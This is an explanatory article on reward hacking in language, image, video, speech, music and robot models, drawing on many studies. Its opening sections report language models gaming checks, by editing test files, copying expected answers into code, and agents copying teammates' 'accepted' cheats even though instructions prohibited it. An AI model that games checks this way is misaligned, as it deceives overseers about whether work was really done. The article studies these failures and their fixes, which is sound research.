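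The exponential formula, which keeps the relative odds of equally rewarded answers fixed, does not predict such a large increase on problems that the model can already solve. One likely reason is that the same edit to the test file works on every problem, whereas an honest expression works on only one, so learning the cheat on one problem makes it more likely on all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that this sharing across prompts can either suppress or amplify reward hacking. It also describes a disagreement over whether RLVR inherits hacking from the base model or amplifies it. In Countdown-Code both happened, since the cheat came from the examples and reinforcement learning made it more frequent.

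The same model also began to cheat on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. Here the model used a different method, copying expected answers into its code. This spread from one coding task to another is much narrower than the broad misalignment that other researchers have reported after reward hacking.

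Training on a flawed check can improve average performance while spreading an unwanted behavior, as with the robot and the drawers. Beigi and colleagues found that training on visible tests raised the rate of gaming in Llama-3.1-8B from 3.8% to 56.9%, while success on hidden tests also rose, from 31.6% to 37.1%. In other cases, real performance collapses completely. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. This decline was steeper than the one Gao and colleagues measured with learned judges.

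### Cheating that spreads between agents

A language model can also start cheating without further training, because of what it reads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

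Vaid considers two explanations, that the record gives agents permission to cheat and that it shows them how, and there is evidence for both. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%, so many agents used the method even after its approval was withdrawn.

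In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure is not always enough. Results also differed by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

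The cheating in these experiments is task gaming, because no model's parameters changed. It matters for comparisons between modalities because a language model's behavior can depend on written signs of what a grader accepts, and a system that reads no text could not pick up those signs in this way.

### Which features depend on text?

Four features of these exploits are tied to text, and each has a rough counterpart elsewhere.

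Text consists of discrete tokens, so an exploit can be an exact string. The lists of train names are one example, and *Wrong the Same Way* mentions judges that accept non-word symbols or stock opening phrases. Pictures, sounds and movements vary continuously, so the equivalent exploit is a small shift applied everywhere, such as a tint across every image, a flatter pitch in every spoken sentence, or a gripper that always stops where it only appears to hold the object. A string search can't find such a shift, but comparing averages over many outputs with those of the base policy should reveal it.

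A chatbot also chooses how much to write, so it can pad its answers to raise its reward. An image generator usually fills a frame of fixed size, so its equivalent of padding is extra detail, more objects or stronger contrast. A text-to-speech model has to follow a script but can vary its pace and pauses, and a slow, over-articulated voice might get a higher score from a speech recognizer. A robot that earns reward at every moment may linger in a high-scoring position instead of finishing the task.

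Models could use the crudest cheats in Countdown-Code because they had access to the checking code. Image and speech generators normally output a finished file and cannot edit the program that scores it. They could still influence a judge that understands language by putting written words in a picture or spoken words in a recording. Robots come closer to tampering because they can move objects, or themselves, in front of the camera their reward depends on. Wang and colleagues place "camera-angle hacks" in the same category as rewriting tests.

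The last feature is knowledge of how tests work. Language models are trained on a lot of code and discussion of testing, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that extra training on code makes a model more prone to exploit tests. One of the two models that learned to cheat without examples was a coding model, but the other was a small general one, so the evidence is weak. A generator trained only on captioned pictures, recordings or robot demonstrations has little comparable knowledge of its scorer and has to find exploits by chance during sampling. Its exploits should therefore mostly exaggerate things the base policy already does. Systems that use a language model to plan a picture or a movement are an exception, and their written plans are worth checking for references to the scorer.

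## How do image and video generators exploit their rewards?

Developers train image generators against both learned judges that predict which pictures people will like and automatic checks that test whether a picture contains what the prompt specifies. Hong and colleagues trained the same generator separately against rewards of both kinds, and the over-saturated pictures they found came from one of those runs.

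### One generator, four rewards

The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model that produces images as tokens. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps in each of four settings:

- HPS (Human Preference Score), a judge trained on people's choices between pictures
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
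- HPS and the detector combined

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colors. HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose, while the scores for object placement and prompt match fell, and after about 1,200 steps the metrics began to collapse. Training on the detector or on ORM produced simple scenes centered on the named objects. Those runs scored higher on the reward they were trained on but worse on human preference, aesthetics and image quality. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but its pictures were still over-saturated.

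All four settings also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal failure of current rewards. Their measurements show that no reward reduced the artifacts much, but not that training caused them. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the pictures, the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro rose under every reward, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. For that model, the artifacts look more like an existing fault that training failed to remove.

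The 7-billion-parameter version did worse with HPS. Its aesthetic grade rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency with the prompt also fell slightly. If the overall WISE score is the gold reward, this is the only one of the eight runs that ended below its base model, and so the only one that counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. One possible reason is that the larger model produced fewer plainly bad pictures to begin with. HPS may be good at telling bad pictures from decent ones, which would help a weak generator. A stronger one would benefit less from that and be harmed more by HPS's bias toward bright color.

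### Testing reward models on flawed images

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models penalize artifacts. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts. The accuracy figures below count a tie as half right.

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
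| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

These rewards had similar accuracies but different faults. HPS did about as well as chance. The Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image the higher score more often than chance would easily explain. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, but when either scored them differently, it was right about three-quarters of the time.

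The covariance theorem implies that a reward makes artifacts more common only if images with artifacts tend to score higher. In the table, the Aesthetic Score is the reward that favors such images, but Hong and colleagues did not train on it. A reward that scores clean and flawed images equally leaves their relative odds unchanged, which is consistent with the finding that artifacts persisted. The curated pairs are only a rough guide to a reward's effect, because the theorem concerns the base policy's own mix of outputs.

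Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to say whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic search refined the wording of the question on about 200 labeled images, so ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy can't be compared directly with that of rewards built for other purposes. The training results are better evidence. When the researchers added ArtifactReward to HPS, the larger model scored 0.66 for realism on WISE, compared with 0.47 without it, but its aesthetic grade was lower. ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 pairs, so a policy under more optimization pressure could find new errors to exploit.

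A reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to such gaps. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that reward models which predict human choices poorly are easier to exploit. Their example is CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text and agreed with people on 60% of image pairs. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered two human-preference scores by 2.8% and 4.4%. HPS agreed with people on 73% of pairs, yet training on it still made the larger Janus-Pro worse. Its 53% agreement on flawed images would have been a better indicator of this risk.

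### Exploiting a check

Checks on images leave even more unspecified. GenEval, for example, is a common check that uses an object detector to verify the number, color and position of objects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that preference rewards make a model settle on favored styles and colors, while checks typically do more severe damage, such as simplified or missing backgrounds. The language models that listed the eastbound trains by name also exploited what their check left unspecified.

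Image generators can exploit rewards for legible text. A prompt might ask for a jewelry shop window with a sign reading "diamond sale", and the reward measures how accurately software can read the words. *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024) reports that a generator trained this way drew many small copies of the same letter until the researchers added a penalty based on the number of characters. In *GDRO* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues report a different exploit in the image model FLUX.1, which they trained with a reinforcement learning method called Flow-GRPO. The lettering grew very large and the rest of the picture became unnatural.

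The damage was much clearer in human ratings than in scores from UnifiedReward, an automatic judge. Raters compared images from the untrained model and three trained versions. In 83% of comparisons, they rated the three trained versions as tied on text accuracy, but they chose the most heavily trained version as best in overall quality only 8% of the time, compared with 33% for the untrained model. UnifiedReward's style score fell only from 3.26 to 3.05, and its score for prompt match rose for a GenEval run that the researchers considered severely hacked. A study that used UnifiedReward as its gold reward could have missed most of the problem.

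A check on a picture is also less exact than a check on a program. Software can compare a number with the right answer, but it needs a neural network to read a sign or find a dog. Wang, Chen and colleagues show a picture whose text was correct but so slanted that the text-reading network gave it half marks. A generator can therefore exploit such a check by meeting the written rule while ruining the picture, or by fooling the network that applies the rule.

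Vector graphics come closest to the language cases, because the model writes code that a program then draws. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes a model rewarded for how closely its drawing matched a target image. The model's code also set the size at which the program drew both images for comparison, and the model learned to declare a canvas so small that most of the detail vanished and the two images looked alike. This is similar to rewriting a test file, since the model controlled part of its own scoring. In another setup, the reward was CLIP's estimate of how well the drawing matched a text prompt, and the model wrote the prompt across the picture.

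### Following the reward's gradient

One way to exploit a reward is to follow its gradient, which is much easier with images than with text. An image reward is usually a neural network applied to pixel values, so its gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score. Text has no direct equivalent because it is made of discrete tokens, and most language model training uses only the score of each finished answer.

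In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) carried this gradient back through the noise-removal steps into the generator's parameters. Their method maximized an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. The pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical. The researchers also used the method to produce adversarial examples, images that cause a classifier to make a mistake.

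The connection follows from a short calculation. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$,

$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \nabla r(x)\cdot\delta.$$

If each pixel value $x_i$ can change by at most $\epsilon$, the reward $r$ rises most when every value moves in the direction that increases it, and the total increase is $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial r/\partial x_i|$. A 512 by 512 color image has 786,432 values. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the derivatives average 0.001 in absolute value. Shifting every value by 0.001, which nobody could see, would then raise the reward by about 0.79.

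Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking in image generators is a kind of adversarial attack on the reward model. They measure how sharply the reward falls near a generated image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a change to the whole image and $\rho$ limits its size. A large $S$ means that the high score depends on details that a tiny change would destroy. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, they tracked $S$ alongside two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with the first and −0.67 with the second. Correlations within a training run are weak evidence, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions will produce them.

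Kim and Sim's intervention is more informative. They replaced the reward with the score an image gets after a small nudge in the direction that lowers the score most, and nudged the generator's parameters in a similar way. With AlignProp, another method that follows the reward's gradient, ordinary training on one benchmark raised HPS, the proxy reward, from 23.6 to 24.9 and lowered PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2. With the nudges, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.5. Because HPS rose further than in ordinary training, the method did more than slow training. However, most of the evidence comes from other reward models, which may share HPS's blind spots, and the human evaluation had only 17 raters.

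Anyone can see over-saturation, so it is not an adversarial example in this sense. When Clark and colleagues trained a diffusion model by following the gradient of HPS, its pictures became more colorful and less photorealistic. Hong and colleagues also got vivid, unrealistic color from a token-based generator that learned only from reward scores. The same flaw appeared with different generators and training methods, which is good evidence that it comes from the reward.

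### Are policy gradients safer?

Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that methods using the reward's gradient are easier to hack than policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning that uses only each sample's score. A plausible reason is that policy gradients reinforce what the generator happens to produce, and random sampling is unlikely to produce the exact pattern of tiny pixel changes that would fool a reward model.

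But large lettering, empty backgrounds and bright colors don't require such precision. Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, produced the oversized text. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training Stable Diffusion 3 with the same method on PickScore improved aesthetics but lowered image quality, and training it on a text-reading reward lowered aesthetics. Both learned and rule-based visual rewards are highly susceptible to hacking, according to He and colleagues. Policy gradients may still be safer against invisible exploits, or they may just be slower to reach the visible ones.

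A fair comparison would stop both kinds of training at the same proxy reward and ask people to judge the pictures. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO in this way with their own method, GDRO, which learns from batches of images generated and scored in advance. When both had a text-reading score of 0.87, raters chose GDRO's picture as best in quality 34% of the time and Flow-GRPO's 18%. Training can therefore damage image quality by very different amounts at the same proxy reward. But neither method follows the reward's gradient, so the result does not settle how the two kinds of training compare.

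### Why video rewards favor stillness

Video adds something that a judge of single pictures cannot measure. Suppose a reward scores each of a clip's $T$ frames separately and takes the average. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t) \le \max_t r(x_t),$$

and repeating the best frame for the whole clip achieves the maximum. A frozen clip can therefore always match or beat the moving clip it came from. Many developers add a reward for temporal consistency to prevent flicker, which makes the problem worse if it measures how similar neighboring frames are, because identical frames get a perfect score.

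In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator with ImageReward, which was built for still pictures. Applying this reward to randomly chosen frames reduced the amount of motion by more than 10 percentage points compared with applying it only to the last frame. They suggest that the reward favors static visual detail because it has no information about how one frame leads to the next.

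Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested more directly whether a reward can favor videos that lose motion. In video editing, an instruction to change someone's clothes should not make them stop walking. For each of 120 edited videos, they made three versions with less motion. One held every second frame for two frames, another held every fourth frame for four, and the third showed only the first frame. A reward combining instruction match, similarity to the source video and temporal consistency gave its highest score to one of the altered versions in 97% of cases. Human raters preferred the unaltered edit to the mildest alteration in 96% of votes.

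A reward that chose at random among the four versions would pick an altered one 75% of the time. Two learned video rewards, VideoScore and VideoReward, did so 80% and 76% of the time, so they look closer to random than strongly biased. However, VideoReward scored the mildest alteration above the original in about two-thirds of direct comparisons. Removing the composite reward's temporal term lowered its rate to 62%, so most of its bias came from rewarding consistency.

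The most surprising result is that VideoReward's motion-quality score was higher for a frozen version of a clip than for the original in 98% of cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, trained VideoReward on 182,000 annotated comparisons, with separate labels for visual quality, motion quality and text match. Perhaps poor motion in the training videos usually came with visible glitches, so the model learned to reward clips without glitches, and a frozen clip has none.

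### When training removes the motion

Li and colleagues then optimized against the composite reward in two ways. In latent optimization, they adjusted the random noise that a single video starts from, without changing the model's parameters. Motion fell by 55%, while the measured match between the video and the text rose from 0.61 to 0.72. In fine-tuning, they used an adapted version of Clark and colleagues' method to change the parameters of UniVideo, an editing model. Motion fell by 61% among videos that had real motion to begin with, and by 28% overall. Text match improved again.

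Best-of-N selection caused no comparable loss of motion, but it chose from natural edits, none of them deliberately slowed or frozen. The reward's effect also varied between models. On CogVideoX-2b, another video model, the composite increased motion by 19%, while VideoScore reduced it by 42% and a reward based on optical flow, which tracks how pixels move between frames, reduced it by 88%. A flaw in a reward model's rankings is therefore a warning, but it does not determine how training will affect a particular generator.

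Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, found a similar loss in the video generator Wan2.1. To save computation, they used a reward model that scored the generator's compressed, still noisy internal representation instead of finished frames. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while a standard measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. That run included a penalty to keep the generator close to real videos. Without it, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Su and colleagues give three reasons for the speed: the representation is continuous, unlike text; no decoder stands between the generator and the reward; and the gradient passes through only one noise-removal step. The reward model was also unreliable before training began, when it already scored generated videos above real ones.

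### A reward with information about motion

Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to what the reward model represents. They trained a simple classifier on a preference model's internal features to tell original edits from altered ones. It identified frozen clips with 96% accuracy but did little better than chance, at 53%, on milder alterations. The preference model's features held little usable information about small losses of motion, so, like the reward model that Chandna and colleagues examined, it lacked the evidence needed to score outputs accurately.

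To supply that evidence, Li and colleagues gave the preference model the pixel differences between neighboring frames as an extra input. They also trained it to prefer original edits to slowed and frozen versions. The new reward model picked the original in every case of the first test. Fine-tuning with it left motion almost unchanged in UniVideo (+1%) and raised it by 9% in CogVideoX-2b. When the researchers removed the extra input but kept the rest of the training, the model again failed to detect the mildest alteration, so more examples alone were not enough.

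A generator rewarded for motion could earn the reward by shaking the picture, so Li and colleagues included videos with random jitter among the examples the reward model was trained to reject. Without those examples, the reward model preferred real motion to jitter only 53% of the time, and a generator trained against it might have learned to shake the picture instead of freezing it.

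## How do speech and music generators exploit their rewards?

A reward computed from single video frames holds no information about motion, and a common reward for speech has a similar gap. It depends on which words a recording contains and on little else. To use it, developers have a text-to-speech model read a script, run the audio through a speech recognizer and compare the transcript with the script. The character error rate is

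$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the wrong, missing and extra characters and $N$ is the length of the script. One wrong character in a 50-character sentence gives 2%. Extra characters can push the rate above 100%.

### Rewarding the transcript

*EmphTTS* (Li, Rech and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "Your appointment is on Tuesday" to show how stress changes meaning. Stress on "Tuesday" rules out other days, and stress on "your" rules out other people's appointments. Either reading, or one with no stress, has an error rate of zero if the recognizer transcribes it correctly.

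Shin and colleagues started from a 1-billion-parameter speech model, trained it on 36,000 hours of Korean, and then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one call-center speaker. Their reward combined the error rate $c$ with $\ell$, an average negative log-likelihood from the recognizer Whisper, which is low when the recognizer assigns a high probability:

$$R = \left(\frac{0.6}{1-\tanh(\tau_c c)} + \frac{0.4}{e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}}\right)^{-1}.$$

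The constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ set how quickly each part of the reward falls. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two parts, so a poor result on either lowers it.

Reinforcement learning lowered the voice's character error rate on call-center sentences from 2.90% to 2.20%, the best of any system tested, but its pitch also varied less. Its Elo rating, which comes from listeners' choices between pairs of recordings, fell from 1150 to 754, the worst of the nine systems rated. On the standard Elo scale, a gap that large means that listeners would choose the original voice over the new one about 91% of the time.

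Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, found much the same with a different model, which voices drama characters in Mandarin. When the error rate was the only reward, it fell below 1%, but raters' score for how well the voice suited the scene and character fell from 3.18 to 2.33 out of 5. They describe the speech as flatter but give no pitch measurements.

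By the covariance theorem, either the reward favored flat speech or the training algorithm narrowed the voice as a side effect. Shin and colleagues' likelihood term could have favored flat speech even if the error rate did not, because two readings with the same transcript can have different likelihoods. Ren and colleagues' run had no likelihood term, so that term can't be the whole explanation.

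Shin and colleagues argue that prosody, the pitch and rhythm of speech, has no reliable automatic reward and that human preferences should be used instead. When they fine-tuned the original voice on 200 human comparisons per round, its rating reached 1190 in the second round, only slightly above the original 1150, with an error rate of 3.60%. In the third round, the rating fell below 1150.

However, at least one part of prosody, emphasis, can be scored automatically. Li, Rech and colleagues rewarded their model when a detector found emphasis on the intended words. Emphasis accuracy, as measured by a separate detector, rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and listeners preferred the new emphasis in 44% of comparisons and the old in 30%. Training changed only the component that sets an utterance's length, so the model had few ways to exploit the detector.

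### Speech that does not end, or ends too soon

Shin and colleagues tried to restore variation to the Korean voice by adding a reward for similarity to the target speaker. Similarity rose, but the error rate also rose, to 42.63%. After speaking the script, the model often failed to produce the token that ends an utterance, so the audio ran on. Listeners still rated this voice higher than the monotone one, 879 to 754.

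Shin and colleagues suspect that the model had partly hacked its reward. This is uncertain because the error rate still made up half of the reward by weight, so such a large increase in errors should have lowered the reward a lot. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from policy collapse, in which the reward itself falls as training becomes unstable. Shin and colleagues report that similarity rose but don't say whether the total reward did, so their case could be either.

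A clearer example comes from Asonitis and colleagues, who trained copies of Qwen3-TTS, an open speech model, on different automatic quality scores. One copy raised its SCOREQ score almost to the maximum by padding the audio up to the length limit. SCOREQ is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings. A quality score not used in training fell from 4.51 to 1.26, and the Elo rating from human listeners fell from 2098 to 1675. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

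SCOREQ had looked like a good choice because, on a set of older synthetic speech with audible defects, it picked the clip that people preferred 91% of the time. Another predictor, DNSMOS, did so only 68% of the time, yet training on DNSMOS did little harm. Asonitis and colleagues explain that such predictors mainly detect defects. On clean commercial speech, which has few defects, SCOREQ's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. The image reward HPS's accuracy on ordinary comparisons also did not show how it would fail during training.

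When trained on a style reward alone, Ren and colleagues' speech model also exploited it at the ends of utterances, by adding repetitive sound patterns. The reward measures the probability that an audio language model assigns to an actor's real recording when that recording follows the generated speech. This version of the model got the best style score of any, but its error rate was 61% and its human rating was 1.15. When the reward combined style with the error rate, the human rating was 3.58, higher than before reinforcement learning.

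The opposite failure is speech that stops too early. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, call their method GOAT. They wanted to reduce skipped and garbled words, which tended to occur when the model was uncertain. Their reward was therefore the model's own probability for a sequence of speech tokens, sharpened by a temperature $T$ below 1:

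$$R(y) = p(y)^{1/T}.$$

Training is meant to make each sequence's probability proportional to this reward. Some runs instead produced sequences that cut off the audio, which the researchers detected when output length suddenly dropped.

A simple calculation shows why this reward can favor stopping. Suppose a sentence needs 200 more tokens, each an even choice between two, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping immediately. Each complete version then has a probability of about $2^{-200}$, but there are $2^{200}$ of them, so together they dominate. At $T = 0.825$, the lowest temperature in the researchers' chosen settings, the complete versions have a total reward of about

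$$2^{200} \times 2^{-200/0.825} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-13},$$

while the single truncated version has a reward of $(10^{-6})^{1/0.825} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The truncated version is now about 300,000 times as likely as all the complete ones together. Real speech tokens are not even choices, but sharpening generally favors a single short sequence over a large number of long ones. Consistent with this, Liu, Fang and colleagues found that lower temperatures brought on the failure sooner, as did faster learning. With careful settings they avoided it and halved the error rate on difficult sentences.

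Averaging the log-probability over tokens would remove the direct advantage of short sequences but could create a different exploit. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026), which uses such an average as a reward for editing speech, warns that silence or repetition could score highest because both are easy to predict. It therefore adds a reward for a correct transcript.

### Pauses for older listeners

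In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to create a Cantonese voice that older adults would find easier to follow. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once in the style of a news broadcast. The researchers trained a reward model to score the elder-directed recordings above neutral recordings and machine-generated speech. They combined this reward model with a pronunciation reward and a KL penalty.

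The professionals spoke slowly, and the policy exaggerated this. Its recordings averaged 27.6 seconds, including 11.5 seconds of silence, while the professionals' averaged 19.3 seconds, including 5.4 seconds of silence. After reinforcement learning, older listeners' ratings fell from 3.55 to 2.70, and pronunciation errors increased.

The researchers detected the exploit by comparing durations and silences with those of the real recordings. They also used the reward model to score three versions of one sentence. The two generated versions scored 3.496 and 3.67, while the professional's recording scored 2.668. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the generated versions therefore had a 70% and a 73% chance of being preferred to the real one, although the reward model had learned to favor real recordings. We can't tell from one sentence how common such reversals were, but the excess silence was an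 average over the test set.

The cause resembles the length bias of language reward models. In a small training set, the preferred recordings were slower than the others, so the reward model could rate a recording higher the slower it was. As in text, the direction of the bias depends on the data. Asonitis and colleagues found that always choosing the longer clip matched listeners' preferences 52% of the time on clean commercial speech, about as well as the best automatic predictor, but only 37% of the time on an older collection.

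Han and colleagues then repeatedly retrained the reward model to score the policy's own outputs below the professionals' recordings. The first stage reduced silence to 6.0 seconds and returned the rating to 3.54. A second stage, with more varied texts, raised it to 3.78.

### Clicks and faint distortions

Some speech generators exploit their rewards by adding sounds that aren't in the script. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) studied a Mandarin speech model that was rewarded when a classifier recognized the intended emotion. The training method, DiffRO, follows the reward's gradient, as some image methods do. Speech tokens are discrete, so DiffRO replaces the choice of each token with a smooth approximation that the gradient can pass through. The model learned to raise the classifier's score by producing mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds like "p" and "t".

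Listening revealed the problem, but the measured damage was small. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on emotional speech, DiffRO raised listeners' ratings of emotion from 3.52 to 3.65 and lowered naturalness from 3.72 to 3.61, though the confidence intervals for naturalness overlap. Listeners also heard more emotion, so the training partly worked and the clicks were a side effect. Wang, Gao and colleagues made the classifier harder to exploit, partly by training it on mixed and slightly altered speech. With the new classifier as the reward, emotion reached 3.78 and naturalness 3.81, which suggests that the old classifier caused the problem.

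Other distortions may be too faint to notice. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained small models to alter recordings to raise an automatic quality score. Each model could shift a recording's compressed representation by a fixed amount. An attack counted as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one other measure, such as intelligibility, got worse. Attacks succeeded on 90% of recordings for the quality score NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. Two other automatic judges gave the recordings altered to raise their SSL-MOS score almost the same ratings as before, so those changes may be hard to hear.

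These figures cover only one kind of attack and depend partly on chance. Five attack models that differed only in their random starting point had success rates between 0% and 38% against the same scorer, so one failed attack is poor evidence that a reward is safe. The weakness also affected training. When Alavi and Williamson trained a noise-removal model with an SSL-MOS scorer as its reward, the reward rose by 0.26 points, while PESQ, a standard measure that compares the output with the clean original, fell by 0.23.

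Models can exploit PESQ itself. *The PESQetarian* (2024) describes models trained only to raise their PESQ scores. Alavi and Williamson note that one of these models reached a state-of-the-art score of 3.82 but did very poorly in a listening test.

### Accompaniment that plays safe

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained models to add chords to a melody while someone plays it, in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. The model must choose each chord before receiving the note that will sound with it. A set of learned reward models gave higher scores to chords that fit the melody, and simple rules penalized long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord more than four times in a row.

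The coherence reward encouraged a few simple chords that fit the melody but rarely changed. A musician who played with one such model complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The rule against repetition didn't prevent this, because alternating between two chords never breaks it. Some caution makes sense when the next note is unknown, but a model trained only to imitate songs faced the same uncertainty and produced more varied chords, though they matched the melody less well. A KL penalty did not solve the problem.

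Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's chords from those in real songs. The extra reward is $-\log(1 - D(y))$, where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a chord sequence is real. The discriminator receives only the chords, so it can penalize an unnatural progression but not a poor match with the melody, which the coherence reward covers. It keeps learning during training, so it can learn to recognize a repetitive pattern that earns a high reward at first. Han and colleagues' retrained reward model works similarly.

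In simulations, the new model's chords were much more varied and still fit the melody. Removing only the discriminator's reward brought the repetition back, which is good evidence that this reward had prevented it. Musicians also rated the new model higher than an earlier one for control and speed of adaptation. Their ratings are weaker evidence, because the earlier model also had less training data and no bonus for varied choices.

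### Which exploits depend on sound?

An exploit carries over directly from text if it can be described as a pattern of tokens, regardless of how the tokens sound. Failing to stop, stopping too soon and repeating an ending all qualify. So do the repeated chords, because Wu and colleagues' model writes chord symbols, not audio. The flat voice and the clicks do not qualify, because they exist only as pitch and noise. Alavi and Williamson's faint distortions most closely resemble adversarial changes to images.

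The pauses for older listeners partly resemble a chatbot's padding. A learned judge favored length in both cases, but the speech model added time instead of words. A developer who tracked output length, as one would for a chatbot, could notice the long pauses, missing endings and cut-off sentences, but not the monotone or the clicks. The monotone voice would also have passed any intelligibility test.

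Finding those failures takes pitch measurements or human listeners, and the listening tests are small.

| Study | People | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 27 | 596 votes on 50 sentences |
| Ren and colleagues | 48 | 30 test cases |
| Li, Rech and colleagues | 25 valid submissions per test | pairs of recordings |
| Asonitis and colleagues | 30 | 300 comparisons on 30 sentences |
| Han and colleagues | 8, aged 66 to 83 | 10 sentences per system |
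| Wang, Gao and colleagues | 20 | 50 sentences |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 musicians | three live tasks per system |
| Liu, Fang and colleagues | none | automatic measures only |
| Alavi and Williamson | none | automatic measures only |

A small test can still detect a large effect. Han and colleagues had only eight listeners, but the ratings fell by 0.85 points, with margins of error of about 0.2. With so few listeners, a test could easily miss a real loss of quality from slight distortions.

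## How do robots exploit learned rewards?

A robot that learns from camera footage can raise its reward by changing what appears on camera. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the best-known example, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. Christiano and colleagues also report that collecting comparisons throughout training prevents a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. That can't help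 when the evaluators themselves misjudge the clips.

### Scoring video against an instruction

Developers now often use a vision-language model in place of the human evaluator. The model receives camera frames and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of such a model: one compares two frames, one estimates progress from 0 to 1, and one detects whether the task is complete. All three improved the performance of simulated robots, and the progress estimate helped most.

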